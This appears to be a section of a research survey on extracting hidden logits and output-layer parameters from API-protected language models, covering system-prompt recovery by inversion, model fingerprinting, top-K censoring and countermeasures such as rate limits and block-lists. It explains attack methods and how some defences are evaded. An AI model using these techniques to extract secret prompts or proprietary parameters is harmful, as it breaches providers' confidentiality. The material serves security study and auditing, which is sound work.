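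Each prompt took about 14,300 token decisions. About 14,020 of them went to bisecting the gaps of the 511 other tokens, at 27 decisions per gap. The remaining 260 or so recovered an original logit through the rounding effect described in the previous section, which supplied the common shift. Gaps alone leave an unknown row of numbers added to every row of the output matrix, which caused a root-mean-square error of 0.189. Including the common shifts reduced the error to about one millionth, apart from the unavoidable transformation G.

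The experiment shows that token identities can yield logits precise enough for the whole calculation when the scores are stable. Chen and Gong bisected each gap separately, so a better method could use fewer queries per prompt. At 3.7 queries per logit, 511 gaps would take about 1,900 queries, though with somewhat lower precision.

### Fewer queries for each new prompt

The toy model shows how the shortcut from the comparison of methods works, in which a user measures only about h logits for each new prompt and calculates the rest. Suppose the user has stored the columns for prompts 1 and 2 and measures just two gaps for prompt 3, −0.5 for "midnight" and −2.5 for "hill". If the new column is a times the first plus b times the second, then

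−1.5a − 2b = −0.5

−3a − b = −2.5

The solution is a = 1 and b = −0.5, which gives "spoon" a gap of −4.5 without a single query about "spoon".

The saving depends on how much larger the vocabulary is than h, and is about a hundredfold for Pythia-70M. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs* points out that one user could do the expensive initial collection and publish the result. Other users could then skip most of the work, which would weaken the protection of a provider that relies on token-only methods being slow. The stored columns are useful only while the output matrix stays the same, so someone would have to repeat the collection after a full model update.

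### Recovering hidden prompts

Companies that build products on language models often put secret instructions before the user's text. Morris and colleagues showed that the model's probabilities for a single next token can be enough to reconstruct such instructions.

In a preliminary experiment, researchers replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym. Far past the replaced word, the likely next tokens were almost unaffected, but the probabilities of unlikely tokens still differed. A complete set of probabilities therefore contains information about earlier words that have little effect on what comes next. Much of this information is in the probabilities of tokens that an interface returning only a short list of log-probabilities would never show without logit biases.

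"Language Model Inversion" describes a second model, with 222 million parameters, that reconstructs a prompt from the language model's next-token probabilities. It was trained on data from a collection of 2.33 million instructions and handled prompts of up to 64 tokens. For Llama-2 7B, it reconstructed 27% of held-out prompts exactly, with an average BLEU score of 59. BLEU measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. For the chat version, it reconstructed 23% exactly, with an average BLEU score of 58.

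The trained system has the clearest advantage over asking for the prompt when a model has learned not to disclose its instructions. With the chat model, the best of 20 messages designed to make it repeat its instructions recovered none of the prompts exactly. With the base model, the best message recovered 37%, more than the trained system did. The trained system did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. On the chat model, it exactly recovered 8% of programming tasks and 7% of prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour.

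Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so measuring every token's logit gap from the top token would take about 118,000 queries at 3.7 per logit. The low-dimensional shortcut reduces this to about 15,000. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, uses compressed distributions for the same goal.

### Identifying a model from its outputs

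The set of all logit vectors a model can produce, called its output space, also works as a signature. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs* tested an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M against the output spaces of other checkpoints and similar models. The output fit only the space of the checkpoint that produced it. An outsider who records a model's output space can therefore watch for unannounced changes, and the paper suggests how to interpret them.

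| Logits for a fixed prompt | Output space | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | no update |
| changed | same | a new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the output matrix alone |
| changed | changed by a matrix of low rank | fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the weights |
| changed | changed throughout | full fine-tuning |

The third case is still a proposal because the paper leaves an efficient test for it to future work. The signature could also expose a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence. A match would be strong evidence that the company is using that model. Slight fine-tuning changes the signature, so a mismatch would prove little.

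Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues found that the order of the tokens is enough to identify a model, without any probabilities (*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, 2026). A model with a small hidden dimension can't put its tokens in every possible order. In the toy model with h = 2, each of the six pairs of tokens swaps order once as the hidden vector turns through half a circle, so a full turn produces only 12 of the 24 possible orders. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the share of orders a model can produce is so small that an order from one model will almost certainly be impossible for another.

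They tested this with 100 complete rankings from a Pythia-70M checkpoint. After one further training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of them. A partial ranking can also distinguish models. In a single test, the ranking of Olmo 3 8B's 2,481 most likely tokens distinguished it from its instruction-tuned version.

Forging such a signature would require finding another output matrix that allows the same rankings. Finlayson and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient solution. The proof concerns the worst case, so they also tried forging one for a small random matrix with 128 rows and 64 columns. They generally could not fit more than 50 rankings. When they fit 48, the resulting matrix could not produce any of 2,000 other rankings from the original.

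But complete rankings also reveal an approximation of the output matrix, contrary to the common assumption that only log-probabilities do. Finlayson and colleagues recommend returning a ranking long enough to identify the model but too short to reconstruct the matrix. Anyone who can use biases to measure the gaps between logits can get around this limit by sorting the tokens into a complete ranking.

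### What a short list of scores hides

Limiting the reply to the K most likely tokens is a common restriction. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculate how much uncertainty this leaves when users have no biases. Suppose the interface returns the K highest logits, up to a common shift, and let τ be the lowest of them. Every hidden logit can be anywhere below τ. The total probability of the hidden tokens therefore lies between zero and

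U = (l − K) × exp(τ) / (A + (l − K) × exp(τ))

where l is the vocabulary size and A is the sum of the exponentials of the K visible logits. In the original toy example with K = 2, the visible logits are 5.0 and 3.5, so "hill" and "spoon" could together have any probability up to 26.7%. Their true total is 4.1%.

For a small Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, U averaged 0.91 at K = 20 and was still 0.81 at K = 100. An interface that returns log-probabilities instead of logits leaves less uncertainty, because subtracting the visible probabilities from 1 gives the exact total probability of the hidden tokens. This total averaged 0.18 at K = 20.

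Hiding most of the distribution did much less to protect the model's abilities. Nie and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, then tried to pass this improvement on to a copy of the original model. Training the copy on the top K logits for the same kind of problem transferred 12% of the improvement, training it on all the logits transferred 56%, and training it on the improved model's written solutions transferred 96%. A provider can therefore hide the logits completely and still give away most of a skill through ordinary text, although this experiment favoured imitation because it used one small model to teach a copy of its own starting point.

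### Restrictions and what they cost

Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces after the disclosure. In 2024, OpenAI stopped biases from affecting the returned log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues had suggested a similar rule, which would let users request biases or log-probabilities but not both in one query. Either rule defeats the methods that read biased log-probabilities, and users lose only the direct view of how a bias changes the distribution. The protection is modest, however, because token-only methods still work, though with about 15 times as many queries.

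Removing biases altogether would stop all the methods that compare biased scores. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs* reported no known way to recover full outputs from such an interface, although Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as unrestricted temperature, could also leak information. Users would lose much more, because they can use biases to ban words, keep output to a required format or imitate the effect of fine-tuning. The 2026 work on black-box adaptation uses learned biases to adapt a model whose weights the user can't change, and the calibration method described earlier needs biases to set its thresholds.

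A block-list would let users forbid tokens, a common use of logit biases, but not adjust their scores by chosen amounts. Carlini and colleagues say this would prevent their attack, and it does remove the adjustable threshold that bisection needs. However, users could still learn the order of the tokens. With greedy decoding, forbidding the top token reveals the second, and forbidding both reveals the third. Complete rankings were later found to expose an approximate output matrix, so a block-list would need a cap on its length. A cap of 300 would reveal the order of at most 301 tokens.

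Finding a model's hidden dimension, h, takes more than h logits for each prompt, so a provider could try to prevent it with a rate limit on biased queries per prompt. If an interface returns five log-probabilities, allowing only h/5 biased queries per prompt would keep the user below that number. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the limit would be about 819. An interface that returns only the top token could allow up to about 15,000, since recovering each logit takes 3.7 queries. Few ordinary uses need hundreds of differently biased copies of one prompt, so most customers might never notice the limit. Enforcement is difficult because the provider must choose a limit that doesn't disclose h, record every user's queries, and combine records across accounts to catch someone who opens several. Carlini and colleagues regard that shared record as a serious privacy risk.

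Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered matrix less accurate, but also makes the model's output less useful. The noise has to be the same whenever a user repeats a prompt, or averaging would remove it. The rounding in compressed models isn't enough to hide the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues stored the weights of Llama-7B with 8 and then 4 bits each, and found the same dimension from the same number of queries. They also consider software that detects suspicious patterns of queries, but note that attackers have often evaded such systems.

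A provider could instead change the model. Adding a nonlinear layer wider than the vocabulary would break the low-dimensional structure, but for 100,000 tokens its final matrix would need more than 10 billion weights. A smaller change disguises the model's width by adding false columns to the output matrix and feeding them random numbers. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768, but it doesn't hide the logits. Subtracting the maximum before adding biases, described in the previous section, doesn't hide the gaps between logits either.

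Logit biases are still available through some services and tools. Chen and Gong cite the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. On 1 October 2026 it described the logit bias parameter, though some models offered there may not accept it. Anyone who runs an open model with vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp can also use biases. Finlayson and colleagues call access to log-probabilities increasingly rare, while Nie and colleagues describe a short list of them as typical of production interfaces. Neither group presents a survey.

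### A vulnerability or a means of auditing

Carlini and colleagues treat the leak as a security problem. They warned the affected companies before publication, deleted the data they had extracted and withheld the dimensions of the GPT-3.5 models. They worry mainly about what might follow, acknowledging that learning the last layer has no obvious immediate consequences and that they see no clear way to extend the method to deeper layers. But knowing the layer could help with other attacks, and its recovery shows that an interface can reveal exact parameters that the model's owner believes are secret.

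*Logits of API-Protected LLMs* takes the opposite view of almost the same technique, arguing that the benefits outweigh the harms and that providers might choose to leave the access in place. Customers could check whether a model had changed, and a provider could show that it was serving the model it advertised. The paper also argues that a competitor could not use the hidden dimension to rebuild the model or improve its own, and that full outputs only make existing kinds of copying more efficient.

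The two groups disagree mainly about who should bear the uncertainty, and less about the present danger. Carlini and colleagues ask whether extraction threatens providers more than ordinary imitation of their models' text already does. The results of Nie and colleagues suggest that, for copying a skill, it may not. They leave open whether exact knowledge of the last layer would make other attacks easier, which would worry a cautious provider. A provider could also allow audits without accepting the auditing argument, by giving selected inspectors access that it denies to the public. Customers would then have to trust the inspectors instead of checking for themselves.

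Short token rankings might partly meet both demands, because they could identify a model without exposing its output matrix. For Olmo 3, however, the ranking had to contain about 2,500 tokens, far more than the five or 20 that interfaces have typically returned. Checking a ranking also requires a copy of the output matrix, which is available to someone investigating whether leaked weights are genuine. A customer who wants to know whether a closed model changed last week has no such copy and would still need log-probabilities or biases.
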